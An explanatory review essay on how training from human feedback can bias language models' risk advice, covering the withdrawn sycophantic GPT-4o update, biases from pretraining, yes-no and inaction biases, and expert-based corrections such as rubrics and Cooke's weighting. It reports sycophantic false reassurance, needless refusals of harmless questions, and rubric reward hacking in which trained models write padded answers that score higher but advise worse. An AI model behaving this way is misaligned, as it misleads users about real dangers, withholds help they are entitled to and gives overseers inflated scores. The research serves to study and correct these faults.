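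OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and the results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests also looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

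In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to four employees, users in the trial preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss that problem. The version OpenAI restored also had faults, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

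People who press the thumbs-up button are usually rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic than independent raters would, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They did not test the conjecture. If it is right, an owner who hopes it is safe to run the generator in the garage would judge the two answers less reliably than a stranger, and might also rate them before starting the engine.

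The withdrawn GPT‑4o update is the clearest public example of user approval apparently pushing a widely used model in the wrong direction, but it was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed the model's memory and added more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account measures whether the model understated physical dangers.

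OpenAI later scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, though nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI calculated the smallest penalty that would work. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones.

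Some users complained that the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The memo linked to the announcement included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

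## What language models have been shown to inherit

In the generator example, the base model gave false reassurance in 30 percent of its answers before any rater had voted. A real model could learn to do this from its pretraining text, which was written by people with the usual fears and blind spots, or later from sample answers or raters' choices. Better raters should prevent the error if raters' choices cause it, but an error learned from pretraining text is there before anyone votes, so later training has to remove it.

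### Lay risk ratings predicted from text

Bhatia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Perception*, showed that word use in ordinary text can predict how risky people consider a hazard. The method represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. "Asbestos" should therefore be closer to "toxic" than to "picnic". Bhatia fitted a model to predict participants' risk ratings from these embeddings, and it also predicted ratings for hazards it had not been fitted on.

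Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They collected the Basel Risk Norms, which are average ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to nuclear energy. People rated how risky each source was and also placed it on nine scales like those of the 1978 study, including dread, newness and controllability. The researchers then predicted the risk ratings from these scales, from text, and from free associations, which are the words that a cue word brings to mind. The table shows how much of the variation in risk ratings each of the three explained for hazards not used in the fitting.

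| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Nine scales | 82% |
| Free associations | 75% |
| Text (GloVe, an older embedding) | 72% |
| Text (BERT, a newer language model) | 68% |
| GloVe and free associations | 79% |
| Nine scales and free associations | 91% |

Text alone came within about 10 percentage points of the scales and matched them only when combined with free associations. That is still impressive, because the scales consist of people's opinions of the same hazards, while nobody wrote the text to measure risk.

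A language model therefore has access to much of how lay people feel about risk, but its answers may not reflect those feelings. Hussain and colleagues had to fit their predictions to people's ratings, and chatbots also learn from text containing death rates and official safety advice. Perceived risk also follows actual risk to some extent, so even a model that had learned only the actual risks could predict some of the variation in people's ratings. A stricter test would be to predict people's errors, such as how far their estimates of deaths differ from recorded deaths.

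### Biases from pretraining and from sample answers

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model gets its cognitive biases from pretraining or from instruction tuning, the stage in which it learns from sample answers. They took two open models with different biases, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on its own set of sample answers and on the other's. They trained each combination with three different random seeds, because chance alone can change a model's biases.

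They then measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what percentage to allocate to some purpose, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74 percent. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means the added wording made no systematic difference.

Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models trained on the same sample answers. This was measured with a silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are clearly separate and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.10, compared with 0.03 by sample answers and 0.01 at random. Pretraining therefore explained more of the similarity in biases, but even the best grouping was loose. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers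 had trained showed the same pattern.

Some of these biases barely showed before instruction tuning. One test measured whether a model judges a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 after pretraining, but −0.32 and 0.50 after each was tuned on its original sample answers. When the researchers swapped the sample answers, most versions of OLMo still scored below zero and most versions of T5 above it. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that later training brings out. If they are right, a developer who tests only the pretrained model could miss a bias that came from the pretraining text.

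The experiment included only two pretrained models, which also differ in architecture, so their training text may not explain all of the difference between them. It tested sample answers rather than raters' choices, so it doesn't show how much bias RLHF adds.

### A bias towards inaction after chat training

The best evidence about later training comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with chatbots such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in four studies, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first study, 285 people recruited from a representative US sample and four models responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended inaction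 more often than people did, even when acting might help more people, and whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

The second study, with 474 new participants, used reworded versions of the dilemmas and again found the bias towards inaction. It also found that the models tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4o did not show this bias towards "no". The third study found both biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to help a roommate.

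The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. One of the researchers, Maximilian Maier, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

The comparison makes it likely that chat training brought out the biases in Llama 3.1, but it doesn't show whether sample answers, raters' preferences or safety rules were responsible. The result is also compatible with Itzhak and colleagues' findings, since a bias absent from the pretrained version's answers could still depend on something the model learned in pretraining.

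A bias towards inaction, like a misjudgment of risk, can lead people to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose a vaccine has a 5 in a million risk of death and prevents a disease with a 50 in a million risk. Someone who refuses the vaccine because they think it is more dangerous than the disease has made a factual error. Someone who accepts both figures may still refuse because they think causing a death is worse than allowing one, which is a value judgment. Dilemmas usually state what each choice will lead to, so the bias that Cheung and colleagues found is closer to a value judgment.

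The bias toward inaction also doesn't predict the errors in the generator and flight questions. The correct advice is not to start the generator in the garage, and the bias would favor that advice. Driving and flying are both actions, so the bias wouldn't favor driving.

### When "no" is only a word

The tendency to answer "no" could produce either kind of error, depending on how the user phrases the question. "No" is the right answer to "Is it safe to run a generator in the garage?" but a deadly answer to "Is it dangerous to run a generator in the garage?" For an airline flight, "no" would be a false alarm with the first wording and correct with the second.

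Other research confirms that the format of a question affects models' answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" made answers equivalent to "no" 31 to 203 percent more common, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

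Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated three possible causes of yes-no bias in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A model may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or rejecting a proposal. Huang told these apart by asking whether the model approved or opposed the proposal, reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

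The largest overall bias was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, and the model showed no clear preference for rejecting proposals. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased when asked yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whatever the proposal. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one such bias.

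Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model record them. The results agreed well with ratings on graded scales (median correlation 0.87). A developer who wants to know how a model judges a hazard would therefore learn more from a full answer than from a single "yes" or "no". The experiment did not test the bias towards inaction.

### Needless refusals

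Developers also train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, which can make the models refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words. Someone who asks how quickly a generator can kill a person in a closed garage probably wants to prevent a death, though a poisoner could ask the same question. A model that refuses because the topic is dangerous withholds information that helps people avoid the danger.

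Counting refusals doesn't show whether the wording or the actual risk caused them. Researchers could test this by asking models for the same information in alarming and neutral words and comparing refusal rates. Models could learn to react to wording from people's ratings, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes gave equivalent requests very different harm scores. But raters don't always encourage refusals, and voters on LMArena strongly disliked them.

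Recent models still refuse some questions that researchers consider ordinary. Huang used 20 established dilemmas and analysed two separately because some companies' models refused to answer them. Both were about veterinary care. Two dilemmas are too few to estimate how common needless refusals are, and alarming words may not have caused these refusals.

### Measurements of models' attitudes to risk

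Researchers have also given models questionnaires and tasks that measure people's attitudes to risk. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tested 20 models, most of them from 2022 to 2024. One questionnaire covered how likely respondents were to take various risks and how risky each seemed. The models were far more concerned than people about health and moral risks. They were also unwilling to take recreational risks such as extreme sports, although they often rated these as less serious than people did.

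The benchmark counts low willingness to take risks and high perceived risk as signs of rationality. A model that exaggerated every danger would therefore score well, even if it told travellers that flying was more dangerous than driving. The scores measure caution, so they cannot show whether a model's judgments are accurate.

Two other parts of the benchmark are closer to the errors seen in people. One tests the availability heuristic and is based on the 1978 study of causes of death. GPT-4o and several other newer models were much less prone than people to most of the biases in that group of tests. The other measures the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. On a scale where 1 is the most rational, people averaged 0.59 and GPT-4o scored 0.50, while OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 and V3 all scored 0. Every model scored 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that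 the test had very few questions, but the result is a reason to examine controllability more closely.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared models' lottery choices with those of people in four cities. They told GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, sex, education, income and city, and had the models choose as that person would. From the choices they estimated a coefficient of risk aversion, r, using the formula

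U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

where U(x) is the value a person places on a payout x. At r = 0, only the average payout matters. A higher r means that the person would give up more of the average payout to avoid uncertainty.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

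One lottery in Sydney offered equal chances of winning 20 or 0.5, an average of 10.25. At the participants' average r, this lottery is worth the same as a guaranteed payment of about 7.3, but at GPT-4o's r, only about 1.7. GPT-4o was more risk-averse than people in every city. o1-mini was usually closer to them, and it was less risk-averse than people in Hong Kong.

These lotteries stated the odds, so the models' caution doesn't show that they misjudged probabilities. The models were also predicting other people's choices, and the instruction to consider the potential risks carefully may have made them more cautious. When the researchers used Chinese instead of English for the Nanjing respondents, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.36 to 0.95.

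Models can also understate danger. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated how dangerous a situation seems to a model from how the model responds. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made decisions that the researchers classed from cautious to aggressive. A model counted as more cautious if it acted more carefully at the same level of perceived danger.

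Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the drone ranking correlated at only 0.33 with each of the other rankings, which is not statistically significant for six models. The models also varied less than the people did. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages out people's different attitudes, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from behaviour alone whether pretraining, RLHF or something else is responsible.

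### Stable scores that may not measure risk attitudes

An earlier study, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024), concluded that models have stable "risk personalities" because their questionnaire scores changed little across repeated tests. But a model that always picks high numbers would also get stable scores, whatever the questions were about.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this explanation on 56 models. They used pairs of statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". They describe each response as

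response = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, and b is a lean towards high or low answers. The number k is +1 for a statement that expresses the trait and −1 for its opposite.

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both statements. Its trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the answers, 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, so it is neither anxious nor calm. Its lean is the average answer minus the midpoint, 4 − 3 = 1. On a questionnaire with only the first statement, the model would have scored as anxious.

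In tests of neuroticism, people who agree more with statements about worrying usually agree less with statements about staying calm. The correlation between the two kinds of answer was −0.82 among people but +0.68 among the models, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also tended to agree more with the other. Across five personality traits, a lean toward agreeing or disagreeing regardless of content accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of those between people.

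Those percentages are for personality, and the gap between the profiles from oppositely worded items was even larger for risk. The apparent consistency of models' answers across 29 measures also depended almost entirely on how many items ran in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.95), and it fell to nearly zero when about half did. Behavioural tasks such as lottery choices had the same problem as questionnaires. The problem was smaller in more capable models, but even the leading ones in the study, including versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, gave noticeably different profiles depending on which way the items were worded.

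A preference for low numbers could explain why the models Zhou and colleagues tested were unwilling to take recreational risks but also tended to rate them as less serious. It doesn't easily explain the models' answers about health risks, which they were unwilling to take and rated as high. Results from Sun and colleagues' drone task are also harder to explain this way, because steering a drone doesn't involve choosing a number on a scale. In their medical and financial tasks, however, lower numbers generally meant more caution, so the preference could have contributed to the perfect agreement between those two rankings.

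Meyer and colleagues suggest that tests designed for people may be unsuitable for finding stable attitudes to risk in models. They do not conclude that models lack such attitudes. They also think chat training is unlikely to have caused the models' tendency towards high or low answers, because the direction differed between models. However, they did not test any pretrained models, so they could not compare models before and after chat training.

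### A test for dread, familiarity and controllability

No published study appears to have measured how dread, familiarity and controllability affect a model's estimates of risk before and after training on human preferences. The comparison of Llama 3.1 versions comes closest in design, but it concerned moral dilemmas. Zhou and colleagues compared an older OpenAI model with a successor trained with RLHF, but they used general tests of rationality.

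Researchers could run the missing test by asking a model how many people each of many hazards kills in a year and fitting the equation

log(estimated deaths) = a + b·log(recorded deaths) + c₁·dread + c₂·familiarity + c₃·controllability.

A perfectly accurate model would have b = 1 and zero for everything else. If b is below 1, the model underestimates the differences between rare and common causes of death, as students did in 1978. The students' estimates for botulism and heart disease alone imply a b of about 0.33. The c terms show whether the model gives different estimates for hazards that kill the same number of people but feel different. If the model makes the usual human errors, c₁ should be positive, and c₂ and c₃ should be negative.

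The researchers would fit the equation to the pretrained model, then again after instruction tuning and after preference training. Nonzero c terms in the pretrained model would suggest a bias learned from text, and a change after a later stage would suggest that this stage had strengthened or weakened the bias. Suppose the equation uses base-10 logarithms and c₁ rises from 0.05 to 0.15 during preference training. For two equally deadly hazards 3 points apart on the dread scale, the model's estimate for the more dreaded one would rise from 1.4 to 2.8 times its estimate for the other.

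Something other than raters' fears could still have caused the change. To check, researchers could run the last stage twice from the same starting point, once with ordinary raters' votes and once with votes from people who had seen the death rates. If c₁ rose only with the ordinary raters' votes, their mistaken beliefs would be the likely cause.

The Basel Risk Norms could supply most of the ratings, although they split familiarity into two scales, one for how new a hazard is and one for how well known it is, and a high score for control means "uncontrollable". Many of their 1,004 entries would have to be left out because nobody records deaths from them. When researchers ask models about a catastrophe that has never happened, as in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), no death count can show whether the answer is too high or too low. Dread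 and controllability also tend to vary together, so the test would need many hazards to separate their effects.

A model's preference for high or low numbers would affect this test less than it would affect a questionnaire. If the model inflated every estimate by the same proportion, only *a* would change. Pretrained models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers would need a prompt that works at every stage of training, such as an unfinished sentence about yearly deaths.

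A model may also have memorised the official death counts, which would bring the c terms close to zero without making its advice any safer. It could correctly state how many people generators kill each year and still tell an owner that opening the garage door makes it safe to run one inside. Researchers should therefore also ask the model for advice about each hazard and test whether dread, familiarity and controllability predict how often it gives false reassurance or a false alarm.

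## Correcting lay feedback with expert judgment

If a reward model learns lay raters' mistaken beliefs about danger, developers can draw on the knowledge of people who understand the hazard better. A toxicologist knows how quickly exhaust builds up in a garage, and an aviation statistician knows how rare fatal flights are.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing lay raters | Experts' choices between answers, or answers they write themselves | A model trained on experts' preferences |
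| Writing criteria | Experts' checklists of what a good answer contains | A score for any answer, from a grader that applies the checklist |
| Weighting by accuracy | Experts' numerical estimates, some on questions with known answers | One combined estimate of a quantity, with its uncertainty |
| Anchor items | Lay and expert votes on the same small set of answers | An estimate of lay bias to subtract from other lay votes |

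### Experts in place of lay raters

Experts can replace lay raters without changing the rest of the training process. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the safety of the model's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed over 1,800 answers found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clinicians' input contributed.

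Experts who know the actual risk may still prefer an answer for reasons other than safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well clinicians' preferences match their own safety ratings. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers by 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score meant a clinically important fault. The table lists six of the models in order of clinicians' preference and shows how often each received negative scores.

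| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most popular model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, but across the twelve models with published figures, preference score and harmlessness failures were almost uncorrelated (about −0.06). The models also faced different cases. For example, only models that can read images had to interpret electrocardiograms, and clinicians found a serious fault in 89.9 percent of those answers. GPT-4o can read images, so these cases probably explain some of its inaccuracy.

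Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem. Elhassan and colleagues had 5,168 comparisons in which the voting clinician had also rated both answers. On any single safety criterion, clinicians voted for an answer they had rated no safer than the other in 39 to 46 percent of comparisons. In 19.8 percent, they had rated the chosen answer no safer on any of the safety criteria.

When the chosen answer was no safer than the other, the two were usually equally safe. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated worse on a given criterion in only 2.1 to 4.0 percent of comparisons, and choosing the clearer of two equally harmless answers is reasonable. But a reward model trained on such votes may learn to value clarity or length even when the answers are not equally safe. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy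 did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how well a model fits the votes) of 0.59 against 0.55. The two groups overlap, though, because an answer that leaves out a warning is both incomplete and unsafe.

To correct the ranking of models, Elhassan and colleagues then reversed any vote in which a clinician preferred one answer but had rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy. When they refitted the Bradley-Terry model, several cautious models moved up. A developer could apply the same rule to votes before training a reward model. The contradiction rates imply that it would reverse at most about 6 percent of them, and it does nothing about ties. It would also reverse a vote for an answer that was much less harmful but slightly less accurate.

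Experts' time is a further limit. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, or about 2,700 each. Expert-written answers may also become less useful as models improve. In the same report, a panel of physicians rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant above those by other physicians with unlimited time and internet access.

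### Experts who write the criteria

Experts can instead write a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria that a language model applies to any number of answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers released in 2025, works this way. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the test contains 5,000 conversations and drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for dangerous advice. OpenAI now turns its physicians' reviews into such rubrics.

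Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training. In the basic version, described by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights.

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Another version, in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, was used to compare sources of criteria. Models trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 percent on held-out HealthBench questions. Rubrics written by a language model did about as well (35.9 percent) if it could see a reference answer, but less well if it could not (32.0 percent). Models trained on a grader's overall rating, without a rubric or reference answer, scored 23.9 percent. Experts may therefore not need to write every criterion, as long as the model that writes them has a reliable answer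 to work from. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes successful training of models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters on expert-written rubrics.

Adding up rubric points has a weakness, which the table illustrates by scoring two answers to the generator question. One says the garage is fine with the door open but includes many precautions, and the other says only "No, put it outside."

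| Criterion | Weight | Reassuring answer | Curt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to run the generator in the garage | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains that carbon monoxide has no smell | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Recommends a carbon monoxide alarm | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Says to let the engine cool before refuelling | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Says to keep children away | 0.3 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.67** | **0.33** |

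The answer that could kill someone earns twice the reward, although an expert wrote every criterion and the grader applied them all correctly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem after training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on summed medical rubrics. The model's score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

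The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, and added conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that would cancel those points. A model trained this way scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' agreed criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model graded all the answers, so clinicians might judge them differently.

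In the generator example, grouping the first three criteria would reduce the dangerous answer's reward from 0.67 to 0.20. But the curt answer would get nothing, because it doesn't mention the smell or the alarm. Someone still has to decide which omissions are serious enough to cancel credit for the rest of a group.

Training can also exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, against three stronger models. As training went on, the share of the weak grader's newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a better grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Even with the better grader, strong models preferred the trained model's answers when they judged by the rubric but the untrained model's answers when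 they judged without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct.

Rubrics can also limit what a model learns from lay votes. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) proposes a reward model in which votes determine how much each criterion matters but cannot reverse its direction. Even if most lay raters chose false reassurance, the weight of a criterion against it could fall no lower than zero. At zero, the criterion would neither reward nor penalise false reassurance.

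### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Someone has to know how dangerous the garage is before writing a criterion about it, and experts' estimates may differ. Cooke's method combines their estimates and gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. They show this by answering what *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) calls seed questions, to which only the organiser knows the answers.

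For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. These divide the possible values into four ranges with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values fall in the four ranges. To measure the departure from this pattern, Cooke's method calculates

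D = Σ s × ln(s / p),

where s is the share of true values that fell in a range and p is the share expected. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a D at least this large by chance.

An expert scores about 0.62 if the true values fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the four intervals, but about 0.0001 if they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, because half of them then lie outside ranges that should have contained 90 percent. The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and weights each expert by the product when it averages everyone's probability distributions. If two such experts gave equally narrow ranges, the overconfident one would have almost no influence.

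*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college scored better than their students on technical questions, as expected if the method detects expertise. It also criticizes studies that compared Cooke's weights with a simple average, because they judged the results by Cooke's own formula and on the same questions used to set the weights.

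*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports criticism that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions, and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so experts may not do best by stating what they really believe. The paper also shows that related seed questions can make a good expert look bad. For example, an expert who underestimates traffic on rural roads might get five questions about road deaths wrong for that one reason, and the method would count five separate failures.

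Cooke's method probably needs more than ten seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine answers from a panel of language models. Accuracy rose from 85.85 percent with five seed questions per subject to 87.42 percent with fifty. A simpler weighting scheme scored 86.52 percent with five, so Cooke's method was worth using only with enough seed questions.

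For questions about everyday risks, death records could supply the seeds. The seeds should resemble the question of interest, because an expert who knows how many people drown each year may not know how fast gas fills a garage. The method estimates the danger but doesn't choose between answers. A developer can use the estimate to decide whether an answer gives false reassurance.

### Measuring the lay bias with anchor items

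A developer who already has many lay votes could use experts to correct them. Experts and lay raters would both judge a small set of comparisons, called anchor items, and the developer would estimate the lay bias from the difference between their judgments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anchors concern familiar hazards such as generators and ladders. Lay raters choose the reassuring answer 60 percent of the time and experts 25 percent. In log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model works, the offset is

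ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.25 / 0.75) = 0.405 − (−1.099) = 1.504.

On a new comparison that no expert has seen, lay raters choose the reassuring answer 70 percent of the time. Subtracting the offset gives

ln(0.70 / 0.30) − 1.504 = 0.847 − 1.504 = −0.657,

which corresponds to about 34 percent. The correction turns a clear majority for the reassuring answer into a minority. If the base model gave that answer 30 percent of the time, training at an optimisation strength of β = 5 would raise the rate to 97 percent with the original votes and lower it to under 2 percent with the corrected ones.

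The estimate of the offset needs to be precise. If each group cast 200 independent votes on the anchors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the offset would run from about 1.08 to 1.93, and the corrected figure could be anywhere from 25 to 44 percent.

Collecting more votes would not help if the bias differs between hazards. An offset of 1.504 divides the odds of the reassuring answer by 4.5, whether or not the reassurance is false. Suppose 90 percent of lay raters and 90 percent of experts correctly answer that microwave ovens are safe to use. The correction would lower the lay figure to 67 percent, creating unwarranted doubt. On the flight question, the reassuring answer is true and lay raters already undervalue it. If 40 percent of them choose it, the correction would reduce this to 13 percent and make false alarms more likely.

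The bias may also vary among familiar hazards. If the true offset is 0.5 for ladders and 2.5 for generators, the average offset fits neither. A lay vote of 70 percent should be corrected to 59 percent for ladders and 16 percent for generators.

A bias that affects every item in the same way may still vary in log-odds. The three-point shift in the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk adds 0.12 to the log-odds of an even split but 0.39 to those of a 90-to-10 split. An offset estimated from evenly divided anchors would therefore correct too little on one-sided items.

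Developers could estimate a separate offset for each kind of hazard, or fit one that depends on dread, familiarity, controllability and whether the reassuring answer is true. To test the offset, they could estimate it from half the anchors and check whether it brings lay votes closer to expert votes on the other half. If it doesn't, they should not apply it to items that experts haven't seen.

### When the experts disagree

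Anchor items rely on the experts' answer being right, but experts may disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After 90 minutes of practice and discussion, the psychiatrists independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including severity of potential harm, empathy, and clarity about the limits of AI.

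Jafari and colleagues measured agreement among the three raters with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and the results ranged from 0.087 for clarity about AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening. Some of the greatest disagreement was over answers that might support suicidal thoughts or self-harm, where scores differed from the raters' mean by an average of 0.60 and 0.57 points respectively. The raters disagreed about as much on answers that might reinforce hallucinations, and least on answers about ADHD, where the average difference was 0.46.

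In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks. The first was usually satisfied if an answer could not hurt anyone. The second worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed that the model has no information about a user's culture or circumstances, and gave high marks for clarity about AI's limits only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI. That psychiatrist gave 92 percent of answers a 2 on this factor, including nearly all of those the first gave a 4.

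Someone who gives almost every answer the same score provides little information about which answers are better. Subtracting a constant offset can remove a steady difference like this, but it doesn't add any of the missing information.

The study is good evidence that trained experts can disagree even with shared instructions, but weaker evidence about why. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the researchers could not separate the effect of outlook from personal strictness. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so they also could not tell how consistent each person was. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on mental health answers 71 to 77 percent of the time, but this figure includes agreement by chance and isn't comparable with an intraclass correlation.

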